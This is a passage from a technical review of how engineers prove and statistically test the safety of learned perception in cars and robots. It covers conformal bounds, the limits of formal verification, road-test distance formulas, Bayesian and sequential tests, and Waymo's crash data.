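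In one test, a toy car must swing up a hill while a network reads its position from a blurred picture. The team simulated 4,000 runs of 90 steps and kept half of them for testing. With seven regions, the widths of the reachable sets added up to 4.36, compared with 5.51 for the best rival method, whose bounds vary with time instead of position. The errors stayed within the bounds in 95.2% of the test runs, compared with 94.2% for the rival. The proof took 256 hours, about five times as long as the rival's. With only two regions, the new method did worse than the rival.

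In the other test, a one-tenth-scale racing car with lidar goes round a corner. The new method proved that the car stays about 21 centimetres from the walls, and the rival method proved about 20. Each proof took around 200 hours and covered five seconds of driving. These gains are modest, and the 95% target leaves one run in twenty outside the guarantee.

### A calibrated robot in a real room

The calibration data also depend on how the vehicle moves. If engineers enlarge every detected obstacle by the conformal bound, the vehicle takes a wider route, sees the obstacles from new angles, and may make errors that the calibration data lack. Dixit, Mei and colleagues (2024) avoid this in *Perceive With Confidence* by treating each room, with all the positions a planner might use in it, as one sample. For each of about 400 simulated rooms with chairs, they found how much they had to enlarge the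 detector's boxes to cover every chair from every sampled position. Exchangeability then applies to rooms, and the bound holds whatever route the robot takes.

The target was a bound that would hold in 85% of new rooms, at 99% confidence in the calibration set. This required a bound of 0.73 metres, while a method that averaged over positions gave only 0.02 metres. Boxes enlarged by 0.73 metres could block a doorway, so the robot keeps a map and treats a spot as occupied only if every view so far has marked it occupied. This shrinks the boxes again as the robot moves.

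In 100 new simulated rooms, the robot never hit a chair, though it reached its goal slightly less often than with the other methods. The team then ran a four-legged robot through 30 arrangements of real chairs, using the calibration from the simulator, and it was safe in 27. With the averaging method, the robot failed to detect part of a chair in every run and hit a chair in half of the runs. The comparison is convincing, but the 27 successes are weaker evidence that the robot meets the 85% target, since they are consistent with any true safety rate from about 73% to 98%. Using the simulator's calibration in a real room also assumes that simulated and real rooms are exchangeable, which the theorem does not establish.

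### What engineers prove and what they measure

The full claim for the lane-keeping car has three parts, and each can fail for a different reason:

| Part of the claim | How engineers support it | What would make it fail |
|---|---|---|
| The car moves as the equation describes, and wind and slope push it by at most 4 centimetres a second | Physics and vehicle tests | A stronger gust, ice, a worn tyre |
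| With every error of up to 0.7 metres, the car stays in its lane | Proof | A mistake in the proof or the tool |
| On a given drive, no error exceeds 0.7 metres, with a stated probability | Measurement | Rare conditions, new roads, a changed network |

This division makes the system easier to update, because a retrained network needs only a new measurement. A developer who changes the controller has to redo the proof. The measurement also has to be redone unless the data already cover every state the new controller can reach, as in the room experiment.

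The bound on perception error also counts harmless breaches as failures. For example, a drive fails if the error reaches 0.8 metres for one second in still air, even though the car stays in its lane. To claim a crash rate lower than the breach rate, the developer has to measure separately how often a breach leads to harm, and harmful breaches are rarer still.

The contracts in these studies work best for quantities that always exist, such as the distance to a lane line. A limit on position error does not cover an obstacle the network misses, because there is no estimated position to compare with the true one. A contract for that case could require the space marked as occupied to contain every real obstacle, as in the room experiment. Dixit and colleagues tested this only with stationary chairs and list moving people as future work.

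## Checking whether the model behind a proof matches the world

The lane-keeping proof applies to a car that moves exactly as its equation describes, in wind that pushes it by at most 4 centimetres a second. Li, Faghfoorian and Ruchkin (2025), in *What Does It Take to Get Guarantees?*, state when such a proof also covers a real car. They distinguish an abstract guarantee, which concerns a model and the data behind it, from an operational guarantee, which concerns a real system in its real surroundings. Their rule is

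(the model has the property) and (the assumptions hold) ⇒ (the real system has the property)

An assumption links the model and its data to the real system and its surroundings. It must be a claim that could be true or false, so "the environment behaves reasonably" doesn't count. A valid example is that there is no distribution shift between the engineers' data and the road.

The proof guarantees that the car stays in its lane only if all its assumptions hold. If a gust pushes the car by 6 centimetres, more than the proof assumes, the guarantee no longer applies, though the car may still stay in its lane. An assessor therefore needs a full list of the assumptions and evidence for each.

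### Assumptions that researchers leave out

Li and his co-authors collected 423 assumptions and 321 guarantees from 104 papers, published between 2014 and 2024, on controlling, verifying and monitoring physical systems run by computers. They gave the assumptions 637 tags in total, since one assumption can have several. Modelling assumptions, such as the claim that a simplified equation describes the vehicle well enough, made up 53.8% of the tags, while sensing and perception together made up 8.5%. Safety was the most common kind of guarantee, yet perception assumptions made up a smaller share of the assumptions behind safety guarantees than of those behind performance guarantees.

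These figures may understate how often researchers think about perception. The team tagged by hand and may have put some perception assumptions under the broad modelling tags. Their search terms also favoured papers on modelling and verification. Even so, an assessor reading a safety proof should check whether it includes any explicit statement about the sensors.

One of the surveyed papers proves safety provided that no more than a fixed number of measurements are missing from any stretch of a given length. This limit rules out long runs of misses, which an average miss rate does not.

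Li and colleagues also ask researchers to show how a guarantee changes when its assumptions weaken. For the lane-keeping car, raising the largest push from 4 to 6 centimetres lowers the tolerable perception error from 0.7 to 0.6 metres. With pushes above 18 centimetres, even perfect perception can't keep the car in its lane.

### Why nobody can prove the link to the world

On 5 October 1960, the American early-warning station at Thule, Greenland, reported a large group of Soviet missiles heading for the United States. The moon had risen and was reflecting the radar signals. The officers assessing the threat thought an attack unlikely, partly because the Soviet leader, Khrushchev, was in New York. Smith (1985), in *The Limits of Correctness*, argues that a proof of the software would probably not have prevented the false alarm. The program worked as its designers had planned, but their model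 of the sky did not include the moon.

Smith argues that every computer program relates to the world through a model. Logicians have a precise theory of how programs relate to models, he writes, but nobody has one for how models relate to the world. A "proof of correctness" shows that a program is consistent with a specification, and both rest on the same model, so he proposes calling it a proof of "relative consistency". If the specification asks for two numbers whose product is 14, a program that answers 1 and 14 meets it, even if its author wanted 2 and 7. Simulation has the same limit. A simulator is also built on a model, so engineers who measure a landing network's errors only in a simulator can't discover what the simulator leaves out.

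The philosopher James Fetzer went further in *Program verification* (1988). He argued that people can verify algorithms by deduction because algorithms are logical structures, but that a program running on a computer is part of the physical world, so a completely reliable guarantee of its performance "is not even a theoretical possibility".

Ten computer scientists, including Ardis and Basili, objected in *Editorial Process Verification* (1989) that Fetzer had attacked a straw man, since researchers in the field had never promised absolute certainty about programs on real hardware. Fetzer replied that absolute verification is conclusive but can't apply to physical systems, while relative verification can apply to them but isn't conclusive. The two sides therefore disagreed less than their tone suggests. Nancy Leveson, one of the ten, later wrote in a column quoted on egdaylight's blog that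 formal verification "can show only the consistency of two formal models".

The logician Jon Barwise tried to settle the dispute in *Mathematical Proofs of Computer System Correctness* (1989). If a model fits what it describes, he wrote, theorems about the model correspond to facts about the real thing. The fit usually can't be proved, but there can be good evidence for it, as elsewhere in applied mathematics. He thought engineers could model computers quite faithfully, but that users and surroundings were much harder to model. Many failures, he noted, came from situations the designers had not anticipated. On this view, a city street is much harder to model than the computer in the car.

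### Incomplete models, unlisted errors and the need for data

The world has no complete formal description, any model can be wrong in ways nobody listed, and checking a model requires data. Each of these facts causes a different problem for a proof, though critics of formal guarantees often conflate them.

The lack of a complete description matters least, because a proof doesn't need one. The lane-keeping equation allows any push up to its limit rather than predicting the wind. Specialists call a model a sound over-approximation if it allows everything that can really happen, even if it also allows things that can't.

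A 2024 position paper, *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, relies on this idea. It proposes that developers of advanced AI combine a mathematical model of the world, a safety specification and a verifier, which proves that the AI's outputs meet the specification within the model. Critics, including Andrew Dickson, doubted that such guarantees could extend to the physical world. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, written by a co-author of the position paper, argues that a model can be accurate without being exact. For example, it can be true that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees even if nobody can predict its exact value.

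Hatfield-Dodds (2024), in *Formal Verification is Overrated*, supports formal verification as one method among several but thinks many papers promise too much. In a comment on the reply, he called it "risible" to claim that useful over-approximations are feasible, and described the whole programme as "vaporware". An over-approximation that allows everything is always sound, but it is useless because nobody can prove anything with it. Perception contracts that cover all weather have the same problem. Engineers have found workable limits for lane-keeping and simulated landings under restricted conditions. A street with moving pedestrians has many more variables, so a model loose enough to be sound is more likely to be useless.

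Unlisted errors are a more serious problem, because over-approximation covers only the variables the engineers thought of. Allowing for stronger gusts doesn't help if the car meets ice and the steering stops working. But engineers can check a model's predictions by comparing them with what happens, without listing every cause of failure. If the car ends up 20 centimetres from where the equation predicted it would be after one second, something is wrong.

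*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* includes a check that hands control to a trusted backup when observations don't match the model. Researchers at the University of York also want deployed systems to keep checking whether their modelling assumptions still hold. Hatfield-Dodds likes monitoring but considers it pointless for anyone who believes they already have a guarantee. That is a fair criticism of the word "guaranteed", but the transfer rule makes every guarantee conditional, and monitoring provides evidence about whether those conditions hold.

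Monitoring has limits too. A monitor may detect ice only after the car has begun to slide. If the car's measured position comes from the same network that the monitor checks, it may miss a steady bias. If no sensor reports a pedestrian, there is no mismatch to detect until the car hits her.

Other engineering fields also need data and accept the uncertainty it brings. Paulson (2025), in *The philosophical problem of induction, and the problem of Fetzer*, points out that nobody can prove Newton's laws, and that they fail for electrons, yet they are accurate enough to land people on the Moon. He thinks Fetzer's argument works only against someone who wants to stop testing altogether.

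A proof narrows what engineers have to test. According to a colleague of Paulson's, the developers of seL4, an operating-system kernel with a formal proof, still test its speed, code that the proof assumes is correct, and versions of the kernel that the proof doesn't cover. They also check that the verified functions do what the designers intended and work with other software. Paulson adds that tests alone are weak evidence for software. A short drive can show how a car will manage a steep hill, but software that works well in tests can still fail under one very specific condition. Neural networks that change their answer after a tiny change to an image have a similar weakness.

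Assumptions about perception error have weaker support than the laws of physics, though. Newton's laws apply to every car, and people have tested them for centuries. No comparable law relates the appearance of a wet street to a network's error. Engineers have only a measured limit on one network's error in the conditions they sampled.

### Measuring how well a new environment fits the model

Suppose engineers have proved a vehicle safe with data from one city and want to use it in another. Peper, Miao and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy*, estimate how probable it is that the old model still fits. Like the TaxiNet analysis by Păsăreanu and colleagues, their method starts from counts of the network's estimates for each true state. It has three steps:

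1. Engineers divide the possible states into small tiles and calculate a confidence interval for the probability of each estimate in each tile. If the network is right in 90 of 100 images from one tile, the 95% interval runs from 82.4% to 95.1%. A Markov model with such ranges in place of single probabilities is called an interval Markov model.
2. A model checker such as PRISM searches the ranges for the worst combination of probabilities. This gives a lower bound on the chance that the vehicle completes its task safely.
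3. Engineers collect true and estimated states in the new environment and calculate how probable it is that the new error rates lie within the old ranges.

The third step uses Bayesian statistics. It starts by treating every possible error rate as equally likely, then updates on the new data. In the example, if the network is also right in 90 of 100 new images, the probability that its true error rate lies in the old range is about 97%. If it is right in 70, the probability falls to about 0.1%. If it is right in 98, the probability is about 12%, even though perception has improved. The probability measures whether the model fits, so a low value does not always mean more danger.

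The resulting claim is that the new environment fits the model with probability 1 − γ, and that in any environment that fits, the vehicle succeeds with probability at least 1 − β. If γ is 5% and β is 1%, and nothing is known about environments that don't fit, the overall chance of failure could be almost 6%. To support the target of one dangerous miss per 100 million segments in this way, engineers would also have to reduce γ below one in 100 million. Wider ranges make a fit more likely, but they also include worse cases, which lower the safety bound from the model checker.

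Peper and colleagues tested shifted environments only in a simulated task without a camera, in which a vehicle heads for a point whose position it estimates with artificial noise. The proof gave a success probability of at least 69% from the starting corner, although the vehicle succeeded in every simulated run with the original noise. In a separate comparison, halving the width of the tiles raised the bound from 3.6% to 99.98%.

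The fit scores were between 0.65 and 0.78 for four data sets from the unchanged environment and zero for ten shifted environments. But even the mildest of the ten shifts had cut the success rate to about 50%, which a few dozen test runs would have revealed without the score. The team left out smaller shifts because they couldn't tell whether those environments still fitted the model. An assessor would most need the score for these smaller shifts.

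The second test used a simulated mountain car, which has to rock back and forth to climb out of a valley while a network reads its position from a noisy image. The model has 1,008 tiles, with 100 images for each. Peper and colleagues report a success probability of at least 99.9% from two starting states, both close to the top and at or near full speed. The data used to check the fit had the same noise level as the original data, so the test didn't show whether the method can detect a change in what the camera sees.

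The scores also don't measure what the two-level claim requires, which is that every tile fits at once. Each score is the median over all the tiles, so up to half of them may fit worse, possibly including those where an error is most dangerous. Since the method treats the tiles separately, the probability that they all fit is the product of their scores, and 40 tiles with a score of 0.78 bring it down to about 1 in 20,000. Even an unchanged environment would fail this requirement. The median can flag large changes, but it can't be used as 1 − γ.

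The confidence intervals in the first step have a similar problem. The calculation allows for the number of possible estimates within a tile but not for the number of tiles. If each of the 1,008 tiles has up to a 5% chance that an interval misses the true value, about 50 tiles could be wrong. Correcting this would require wider intervals or many more images. Peper and colleagues acknowledge that their method already needs a lot of data and produces large models. They suggest concentrating on the states that matter most to the proof.

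Even with more data, the score would not cover anything the model leaves out. For example, a model of a car's position in its lane could fit a new city perfectly if the lane markings looked the same, even if far more pedestrians crossed the road there.

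## Measuring the failure rate by testing

Most of the proofs so far leave something to measure, such as how often the perception error exceeds 0.7 metres. The most direct method is to drive the car inside its ODD and count failures. In the running example, the assessor wants to know how far the car has to drive to show that it has at most one dangerous miss per 100 million kilometres.

### The distance formula

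Let *A* be the highest acceptable rate, here 10⁻⁸ per kilometre. A car with exactly this rate gets through one kilometre without a dangerous miss with probability 1 − *A*, and through *d* kilometres with probability (1 − *A*)^*d*, which is very nearly e^(−*Ad*). If α is the largest acceptable chance that such a car passes the test by luck, then e^(−*Ad*) can be at most α, so

*d* ≥ −ln(α) / *A*

At 95% confidence α is 0.05 and −ln(α) is 3.0, so the car has to drive 300 million kilometres without a dangerous miss. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 40 km/h would need about eight and a half years.

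The formula appears in ISO 21448, the international standard for hazards that arise when a car's sensors and software work as designed but misjudge a situation. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk for assisted and automated driving* (Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues, 2025), a review from the Technical University of Darmstadt, explains the standard's example, in which an automatic emergency brake sometimes brakes unnecessarily and the car behind may hit the braking car. The example uses traffic statistics to set *A* so that unnecessary braking happens no more often than human drivers have rear-end collisions.

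The standard does not prescribe a confidence level. At 63% confidence the distance is 1/*A*, which is 100 million kilometres in the running example, and at 99% it is 460 million. An assessor therefore needs to know α before comparing two developers' test distances.

### What happens when the car fails during the test

A good car can still have a dangerous miss during the test. If the developer wants to allow up to *k* misses, the distance has to be long enough that a car at the limit would have *k* or fewer with probability at most α:

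e^(−*Ad*) × (1 + *Ad* + (*Ad*)²/2 + … + (*Ad*)^*k*/*k*!) ≤ α

At 95% confidence, the first three cases are:

| Misses allowed | Distance | Chance of passing for a car with half the limit rate | Chance of passing for a car with a tenth of the limit rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 300 million km | 22% | 74% |
| 1 | 474 million km | 31% | 92% |
| 2 | 630 million km | 39% | 97% |

A car that is twice as good as it needs to be will probably fail all three tests. The developer can improve the odds by choosing a longer test, but a pass is likely only if the car is several times better than the requirement.

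The developer has to choose the row before the test starts. Suppose the plan allows no misses, one occurs, and the developer extends the test to 474 million kilometres. A car exactly at the limit then has two chances to pass, which raises its probability of passing from 5% to about 7.6%. With unlimited extensions it would eventually pass. Betschinske and colleagues therefore rule out extending the test. After a failed test the developer has to start again, possibly with a modified car.

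### The classic limits

Engineers first met this problem in aviation, where the usual requirement for critical systems is fewer than 10⁻⁹ catastrophic failures per hour. Littlewood and Strigini calculated that a system that just meets this requirement has about a 10% chance of at least one such failure in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years. They did not consider the requirement unreasonable, because an airliner has many critical systems.

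In *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* (1991), Butler and Finelli of NASA calculated how long it would take to test a system with a 10⁻⁹ probability of failure on a ten-hour flight. Such a system fails on average once in 10¹⁰ hours, so a single unit would take about 1.14 million years to show its first failure, and 10,000 units would take 114 years. Even then, one failure gives only a very rough estimate of the rate.

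They also asked whether developers could get there faster by finding and fixing faults, then extrapolating the improvement. In one program from an earlier experiment, the first fix cut the failure probability per input from 0.98 to 0.11, while the fifth cut it only from 0.0012 to 0.0008. If the trend continued, the developers would have to remove 17 faults to reach 10⁻⁹ failures per hour, even for a slow program that handles one input a minute. Finding the last one would take 42 years of testing at 1,000 times normal speed.

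Littlewood and Strigini found the same diminishing returns in a command-and-control system. Between its 40th and 130th failures, total test time grew almost twelvefold, but the average time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. Frequent faults show up early, and the ones that remain are rare and hard to find. The same probably applies to learned perception, where developers soon discover that a network misses pedestrians at night but may take years to find an unusual vehicle it never recognises.

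Looking back in 2011, Littlewood and Strigini wrote that cheap computers had made very long simulated tests feasible. The main doubt is then whether the test set-up, and the program that marks each result as right or wrong, can be trusted. They also pointed out that they had never set a fixed limit on what testing can show, such as a failure probability of 10⁻⁴ or 10⁻⁵ per demand, although other researchers often cite them for one. The limit depends on the system and on how much testing is practical.

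*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND Corporation report by Kalra and Paddock, applied the formula to cars. American drivers caused 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles at the time. To show at 95% confidence that a driverless car is no worse, a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death. To estimate a rate of that size to within 20%, it would have to record about 96 deaths, which would take 8.8 billion miles. A fleet of 100 cars driving around the clock at 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years for the first test and 400 years for the second.

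Injury rates are much easier to test than death rates, because reported injuries were about 70 times as frequent as deaths. A test of under four million miles could show that a car matches the human injury rate, if nobody was hurt. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not demonstrate safety against fatal crashes by test driving before release, and that a safer car's failure rate is harder to measure because its failures are rarer.

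The running example lies between these cases. At 40 km/h, one dangerous miss per 100 million kilometres is one in 2.5 million hours, which is 400 times the rate allowed in aviation. A large car fleet can therefore drive the necessary distance, but distance is only part of the difficulty.

### Why perception needs more than the formula

The formula treats every kilometre as an independent trial with the same probability of failure. Three features of learned perception make this a poor approximation.

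At 20 images a second and 40 km/h, a car collects 300 million images in about 170,000 kilometres of driving. A developer can't count each image as a separate trial, because consecutive images resemble each other. Suppose a pedestrian is in view for 60 images, and the network's errors in any two of them have a correlation of 0.5. For estimating the miss rate, those 60 images provide as much information as 60 ÷ (1 + 59 × 0.5), or about two, independent images. Kilometres are closer to independent than images, unless the fleet drives the same loop every day. Salako and Muhammad count each decision of a safety monitor as one trial, but accept that even these decisions are only approximately independent.

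Software updates reduce the distance over which each version is tested. If the fleet of 100 cars receives a retrained network every two months, each version drives about six million kilometres. If no failure occurs, that distance supports a claim of at most one dangerous miss per two million kilometres, which is 50 times the target rate. Adding up the distances driven by all versions gives evidence about a mixture of networks, most of which are no longer in use. Littlewood and Strigini point out that a fix can introduce a new fault, and that there is no limit to how much worse it can make a program. They see no way to gain confidence in a fix except to run the program for a long time afterwards.

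According to Salako and Muhammad, one method for carrying some evidence across an update lets the assessor use the old version's record if there is reason to believe that the new version is at least as good. For conventional software, engineers can sometimes support that belief by showing that a change affects only one module. Retraining can change every parameter of a neural network, so the assessor can rarely rely on this argument and needs a comparison of the two networks on the same test data.

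Finally, the test has to match the conditions of use. Suppose a test fleet drives 300 million kilometres without a dangerous miss. Most of that distance is on motorways, where there are few pedestrians, and only a tenth is in towns, but customers will do half their driving in towns. The 30 million test kilometres in towns support an upper bound of one dangerous miss per 10 million kilometres there. Driving in towns could therefore contribute up to five dangerous misses per 100 million kilometres of customer driving, five times the target, even though the total test distance looks sufficient.

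### Splitting the failure rate

*The missing link* multiplies how often a situation arises by how often perception fails in it. ISO 21448 includes a similar split, so that developers can test each factor separately:

rate of dangerous misses = (conflicts per kilometre) × (probability of a dangerous miss in a conflict)

Suppose the car has one pedestrian conflict per 1,000 kilometres, meaning a situation in which it would hit somebody if it did not react, and suppose dangerous misses in these conflicts may account for the whole target failure rate. The car can then have a dangerous miss in at most one conflict in 100,000 (10⁻⁸ × 1,000). By the same formula as before, showing this at 95% confidence takes 3.0 ÷ 10⁻⁵, or 300,000 conflicts without a dangerous miss. The car has to drive 300 million kilometres to meet that many, so the split does not reduce the test distance if the conflicts come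 from ordinary driving.

The test also needs more conflicts once the developer allows for uncertainty about how often they occur. Suppose the fleet recorded 100 conflicts in 100,000 kilometres, and the developer splits the 5% risk of error equally between the two factors. The conflict rate could then be as high as 1.22 per 1,000 kilometres, so the test would need about 450,000 conflicts.

Staged tests can supply conflicts faster. At five minutes per test, ten tracks running day and night could stage 300,000 conflicts in about 100 days. However, the result would apply only to pedestrian dummies on a track, and Betschinske and colleagues list the simplified surroundings as the main drawback of proving grounds. The mix of staged conflicts also has to match the mix on the road. Zhao and colleagues note that tests of selected scenarios can yield a failure rate only if the tester knows how often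 each kind of scenario occurs in use. Otherwise, a developer can fix many faults that would each have caused one failure in 5,000 years and hardly improve the car's safety.

Old recordings are the other source. A developer whose earlier cars have driven 300 million kilometres can replay the 300,000 recorded conflicts to each new network, which also reduces the cost of updates. This works as long as the sensors stay the same, because a different camera, or the same camera in another position, would record the conflicts differently. Betschinske and colleagues found one company that said in 2021 it could convert old recordings for new sensors but had published no details.

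Replay is also weak for testing perception because people usually find the conflicts in the recordings with the help of the old network's detections. Pedestrians the old network overlooked may therefore be missing from the collection, and these are the ones the new network is most likely to overlook too. People or a separate detection system have to search the recordings for such cases before replay can support an estimate of the miss rate.

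Developers can apply the same idea to false alarms. One group split the rate of unneeded emergency braking into the rate of false collision predictions and the probability that such a prediction makes the car brake. False predictions are fairly common, so measuring their rate takes less driving, but estimating the probability still required additional data. Splitting the requirement among several sensors could reduce test driving more, depending on whether the sensors fail independently.

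### Sequential tests

A sequential test avoids the restart after a failure by deciding as the data arrive. Abraham Wald's version, developed in the 1940s, compares two rates. In the running example, these could be the limit of one dangerous miss per 100 million kilometres and one tenth of that rate. The tester tracks how many times more probable the record so far would be at the lower rate than at the limit. Each kilometre without a miss raises this ratio slightly, and each miss divides it by ten.

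If the developer accepts a 5% risk of each kind of wrong decision, the car passes when the ratio reaches 19 and fails when it drops to 1/19. The car passes after 327 million kilometres with no misses, 583 million with one, and 839 million with two. It fails if it has two misses in the first 185 million kilometres. A car with no misses has to drive slightly further than in the ordinary test, but the developer can continue after a miss without increasing the chance that an unsafe car passes.

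The guarantee depends on which two rates are compared. Betschinske and colleagues criticise a published proposal to test driver-assistance systems by comparing the acceptable failure rate with a worse one. That test needs less driving, but it only shows whether the car is more likely to be barely acceptable or clearly bad, so a car somewhat worse than the limit can pass too easily.

### Prior knowledge

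An assessor usually has some evidence about a system already. The developer may have tested it on closed tracks or sold a similar system for years. Bayesian methods can include this evidence in the starting probabilities, called the prior.

Suppose the assessor is 90% sure before the test that the car is at least ten times better than the limit. That is odds of 9 to 1, and 95% confidence corresponds to odds of 19 to 1, so the test has to multiply the odds by only 2.1. This takes about 83 million kilometres without a dangerous miss. That distance is enough even if the remaining 10% of the assessor's belief lies just above the limit, the case that is hardest to rule out.

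One miss removes most of the benefit, raising the distance from 83 million to about 340 million kilometres if the assessor considers only the two rates. Salako and Muhammad show that a more cautious method, conservative Bayesian inference, can give a worse result. It starts from the few beliefs an assessor can justify and finds the lowest confidence that any prior consistent with them could give. In one of their cases, the assessor believes that the system cannot be perfect but sets no minimum rate for either type of failure. A single failure then reduces the guaranteed confidence to zero, and no amount of later success restores it, because a good system might almost never fail in that way. Confidence can recover if the assessor sets a small minimum rate for false alarms and another for misses.

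Most of the saving comes from the 90%, so the assessor has to justify that number. Littlewood and Strigini give the example of an observer who wants to believe that a system will run for a million hours but can test it for only a thousand, and who therefore essentially has to believe it already. Betschinske and colleagues found no accepted method for turning experience with earlier cars into a prior, and they recommend a flat prior, which treats all rates as equally likely beforehand and brings the required distance back to 300 million kilometres. Jeffreys' prior, another common choice, gives more weight to rates near zero and reduces the distance to 192 million kilometres without any new evidence about the car.

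### Near misses and demanding routes

Extreme-value methods use near misses to estimate the frequency of events too rare to observe. Hydrologists use them to estimate the height of a thousand-year flood from a much shorter record. Suppose a network detects a pedestrian more than 1 second late in one conflict in 1,000 and more than 1.5 seconds late in one in 10,000. If delays continue to become ten times rarer with each extra half-second, the network will be more than 2.5 seconds late in one conflict in a million. If the car cannot stop in time when the delay exceeds 2.5 seconds, the developer has estimated the rate of dangerous misses from a few tens of thousands of conflicts.

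Betschinske and colleagues consider this approach very promising. In studies of ordinary traffic, researchers used it to predict collision rates that agreed with accident statistics, with much less driving than the standard test needs. The predictions depended heavily on how the researchers measured closeness to a collision. The calculation also assumes that serious failures are more extreme versions of mild ones. This is a problem for perception, because a network may never recognise a certain kind of vehicle, rather than sometimes detecting it late. Such failures may not appear in the near-miss data until one of them causes a crash.

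Another idea is to drive more where failures are likely, such as city centres at dusk, and correct the result for the extra exposure. Importance sampling does this by weighting each kilometre by how common its conditions are in normal driving, divided by how common they were in the test. If dusk makes up 5% of normal driving and 50% of the test, a dangerous miss at dusk counts as a tenth of a miss. Betschinske and colleagues found no study that had used this correction to justify a shorter road test. Describing a route takes so many variables, from its geometry to the weather, that nobody knows the correct weights. A developer can safely leave out of the test any conditions in which the system is switched off.

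Betschinske and colleagues assessed ten approaches and found that each had missing steps or other substantial shortcomings, and that none could fully replace road testing. A developer could combine several approaches, for example by replaying old recordings, splitting the rate and applying a sequential test to the conflicts, but any errors in the assumptions would also combine.

### Waymo's mileage

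When Kalra and Paddock wrote their report, Google's self-driving cars had covered about 1.3 million miles in autonomous mode. Its successor, Waymo, has since driven 271.3 million miles (437 million kilometres) without a human driver, up to the end of June 2026. It compares its crashes with those of human drivers in the same areas, and adjusts for the parts of each city in which its cars drive most. These are some of the results:

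| Type of crash | Expected for human drivers over the same distance | Waymo | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | about 1,020 | about 180 | 82% |
| Serious injury or death | about 58 | about 3 | 95% |
| Pedestrian injured | 93 | 7 | 93% |
| Cyclist injured | 65 | 9 | 86% |

Differences in reporting can't explain the overall result. Human drivers leave many crashes unreported, so Waymo raises the human injury rate to allow for an estimated 32% that never reach the police. Without that correction, the reduction in injury crashes would still be about 74%. *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), a separate comparison by the insurer-funded Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, covered about 50 million driverless miles up to 2024 and found 81% fewer injury crashes. It used Waymo's own mileage figures, because companies do not have to report how far their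 cars drive.

These numbers are strong evidence that the whole vehicle injures fewer people in these cities than human drivers do. They also limit how much harm perception errors can be causing, because every injury to a pedestrian whom a Waymo car overlooked and hit should be among the seven pedestrian crashes. Seven crashes in 437 million kilometres give a 95% upper confidence bound of about three pedestrian crashes per 100 million kilometres.

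Whether this meets the running example's target depends on what caused the crashes. If perception caused all seven, the measured rate is 1.6 per 100 million kilometres, above the target. If it caused none, the bound for this kind of failure is about 0.7 per 100 million, below the target. Waymo does not publish who was at fault or which part of the system failed. A pedestrian may have run into the side of a stationary car, for example, or the car may have detected her correctly but planned badly.

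Crash counts also leave out many dangerous misses, because a pedestrian may jump back or another driver may brake. False detections are just as hard to identify. Waymo had 88 injury crashes in which one vehicle ran into the back of another, against 169 expected for human drivers, a reduction of only 48%. Some of these may have happened because the car braked for an object that wasn't there, but the counts don't distinguish them from the rest.

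Waymo also pools all its driverless miles, across many versions of the software. It says that splitting them up would weaken the statistics, and that recent versions account for most of the distance because the fleet has grown. Waymo now drives millions of miles a week. At three million, a single version would have to run for more than a year, with no update and no dangerous miss, to support the target by itself. The results also cover only surface streets in cities with little snow. Waymo's cars can ask a remote human for help in unusual situations, so the record does not isolate the performance of the software, let alone that of the perception network.

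Waymo's record also leaves the death rate uncertain. Its distance is close to Kalra and Paddock's 275 million miles, but that figure applies only to a fleet with no deaths. Waymo publishes no separate result for fatal crashes because it considers the mileage too small for statistical significance.

Waymo uses a safety case to decide, before release, whether a new version is safe enough, and uses these crash figures only as a later check. To get a perception failure rate from the same driving, an assessor would need the vehicles' logs. Reviewers would have to take a random sample of encounters, including those that ended without a crash, and compare the network's output with who was actually on the road.

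## Covering the operating conditions with data and detecting unfamiliar inputs

A failure rate measured on the road applies only to conditions like those in the test. If no test car passed a school at dusk in the rain, the assessor knows little about how the network behaves in those conditions. The developer therefore has to argue that the data cover the operational design domain (ODD). No data set covers everything, so many developers also add an out-of-distribution (OOD) detector, a component that flags inputs unlike the training data.

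### Counting combinations of conditions

The argument usually starts from the ODD table. The developer chooses the attributes that could affect the sensors, such as weather, time of day and type of road, and divides each into a few values. Rain might be absent, light, moderate, heavy or torrential. The developer then counts the recordings for each combination of values and collects or simulates more for any combination that has too few.

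Ten attributes with five values each give 9,765,625 combinations. Bounding the rate of dangerous misses at one per 1,000 pedestrian encounters takes 3,000 encounters without such a miss, so doing this separately for every combination would take about 29 billion encounters. Some combinations are impossible, such as heavy snow in a heatwave, but even if the developer could rule out 90% of all combinations, almost a million would remain.

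Pairwise coverage takes fewer recordings than covering every full combination of attribute values. It requires every value of each attribute to appear at least once with every value of each other attribute. Ten attributes with five values each form 45 pairs with 25 combinations per pair, or 1,125 combinations in total. Each recording covers 45 of them, so a few dozen well-chosen recordings are enough.

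Using so few recordings relies on the assumption that two conditions are enough to cause any failure. Suppose a network misses pedestrians only when low sun, wet asphalt and a dark coat coincide. Ten attributes have 15,000 three-way combinations, and 40 recordings can contain at most 4,800 of them, so a pairwise set could easily leave this one out. A single recording of a combination also gives almost no information about how often the network fails there.

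Filling gaps in the training data can still improve a network. Fremont and colleagues found in a simulator that TaxiNet, the taxiing network, performed poorly at certain times of day. After they retrained it on a newly generated set of the same size that covered the day better, it no longer had this weakness and performed better overall.

A dataset with enough examples of rare conditions no longer reflects how common those conditions are. To estimate performance in operation, the developer needs a separate test set with conditions in their natural proportions, or has to weight the results to correct for the difference, as in importance sampling.

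### Conditions nobody named

An assessor can see from a coverage table which combinations of attributes lack data, but not which relevant attributes the table omits. If the table has no attribute for what pedestrians carry, the developer can fill every cell without any picture of someone carrying a mattress. Adding that attribute with five values multiplies the number of combinations by five, and someone can always think of another attribute to add.

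Recordings of ordinary driving help because they include conditions that nobody thought to list, but they are likely to miss rare ones. A condition that occurs once per million kilometres has about a 90% chance of being absent from 100,000 kilometres of recordings.

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) commissioned Airbus Protect, the French testing laboratory LNE and the software company Numalis to look for better methods. Their two-year project, Machine Learning Application Approval (MLEAP), used three aviation tasks: transcribing air traffic control speech, finding damage in photographs of aircraft, and avoiding collisions with the ACAS Xu networks. Galibert, Belkacem and colleagues summarise the test results in *MLEAP* (2024).

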